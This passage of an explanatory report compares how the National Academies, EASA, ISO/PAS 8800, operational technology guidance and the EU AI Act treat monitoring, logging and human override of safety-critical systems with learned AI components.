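| National Academies | Advice | Each learned component should detect unfamiliar inputs and report its uncertainty | Both, but testing the whole is a research gap |
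| EASA proposal | Draft; comments closed in February 2026 | Builds on guidance that asks for records of the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user | Mainly the learned part and its user |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary and provisional | Manufacturers should keep monitoring the AI after release | The AI part within the vehicle's wider system |
| Guidance on operational technology | Voluntary | People stay responsible and can bypass the AI | AI added to existing plant controls |
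| AI Act, Article 14 | Law; high-risk duties postponed | Overseers must be able to disregard an output or stop the system | The system as a whole |

The National Academies go furthest in describing how learned components should affect the rest of the design. They say a car that can't identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down and move closer until it can, instead of acting on its best guess. They also say the people who test a learned component should work separately from those who built it and set their own requirements for test data. Their report concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. It also finds major gaps in the science and practice of testing integrated systems, because researchers mostly measure the accuracy of single models. Engineers therefore don't yet have an accepted test for systems that combine black-box AI with interpretable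 components.

EASA's proposal grew out of a concept paper in which it suggested, among other safeguards, monitoring the learned part's output and handing control to a traditional backup if necessary. This is close to the Simplex arrangement. EASA also requested records of interactions with the user, which would cover part of the last row of the shuttle table. But its 2023 roadmap leaves hybrid AI, its term for AI that mixes learning with written logic, to a later stage. The proposal is not binding until EASA adopts a final text.

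*ISO/PAS 8800* builds on two older car standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that are inadequate even when nothing has failed. Of these standards, ISO 21448 comes closest to the idea of an interaction hazard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, manufacturers derive an AI component's requirements from the system around it, so they do consider how the parts connect. However, ISO/PAS 8800 is provisional, and ISO has to replace or withdraw it within six years of publication.

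The guidance on operational technology treats AI as an addition to existing controls. It tells plant owners to include AI failures in their safety procedures and to keep a way of running the plant without the AI. It also advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. For the reactor in the earlier example, this would mean keeping the fixed alarm and the operator's manual valve. The guidance wouldn't tell the operator what to do when the predictor warns and the alarm doesn't sound.

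Article 14 of the EU AI Act has the most legal force but takes effect last. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, avoid trusting it too much, and override it or stop it in a safe state. The safe state matters because a stop button alone could leave a shuttle standing on a tram line. Article 12 requires automatic logs, but in such general terms that a record of final outputs might be enough. Such a record wouldn't show what the learned component proposed or why a rule changed it.

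The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed these duties from August 2026 and August 2027 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in road traffic management or the supply of water, gas and electricity. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval. Cars and aircraft are largely exempt because the Act leaves them to their own approval laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account when legislators next add rules on AI. A robotaxi maker therefore can't determine from Article 14 alone what its cars must log.

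The right to override is also of little use if nobody can exercise it in time. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an organisation can formally keep a person in the loop who lacks the time, evidence or authority to disagree with the machine. Article 26 of the Act partly addresses this, since organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. But it sets no time limit for them to respond, and slow responses were the problem in the San Francisco blackout.
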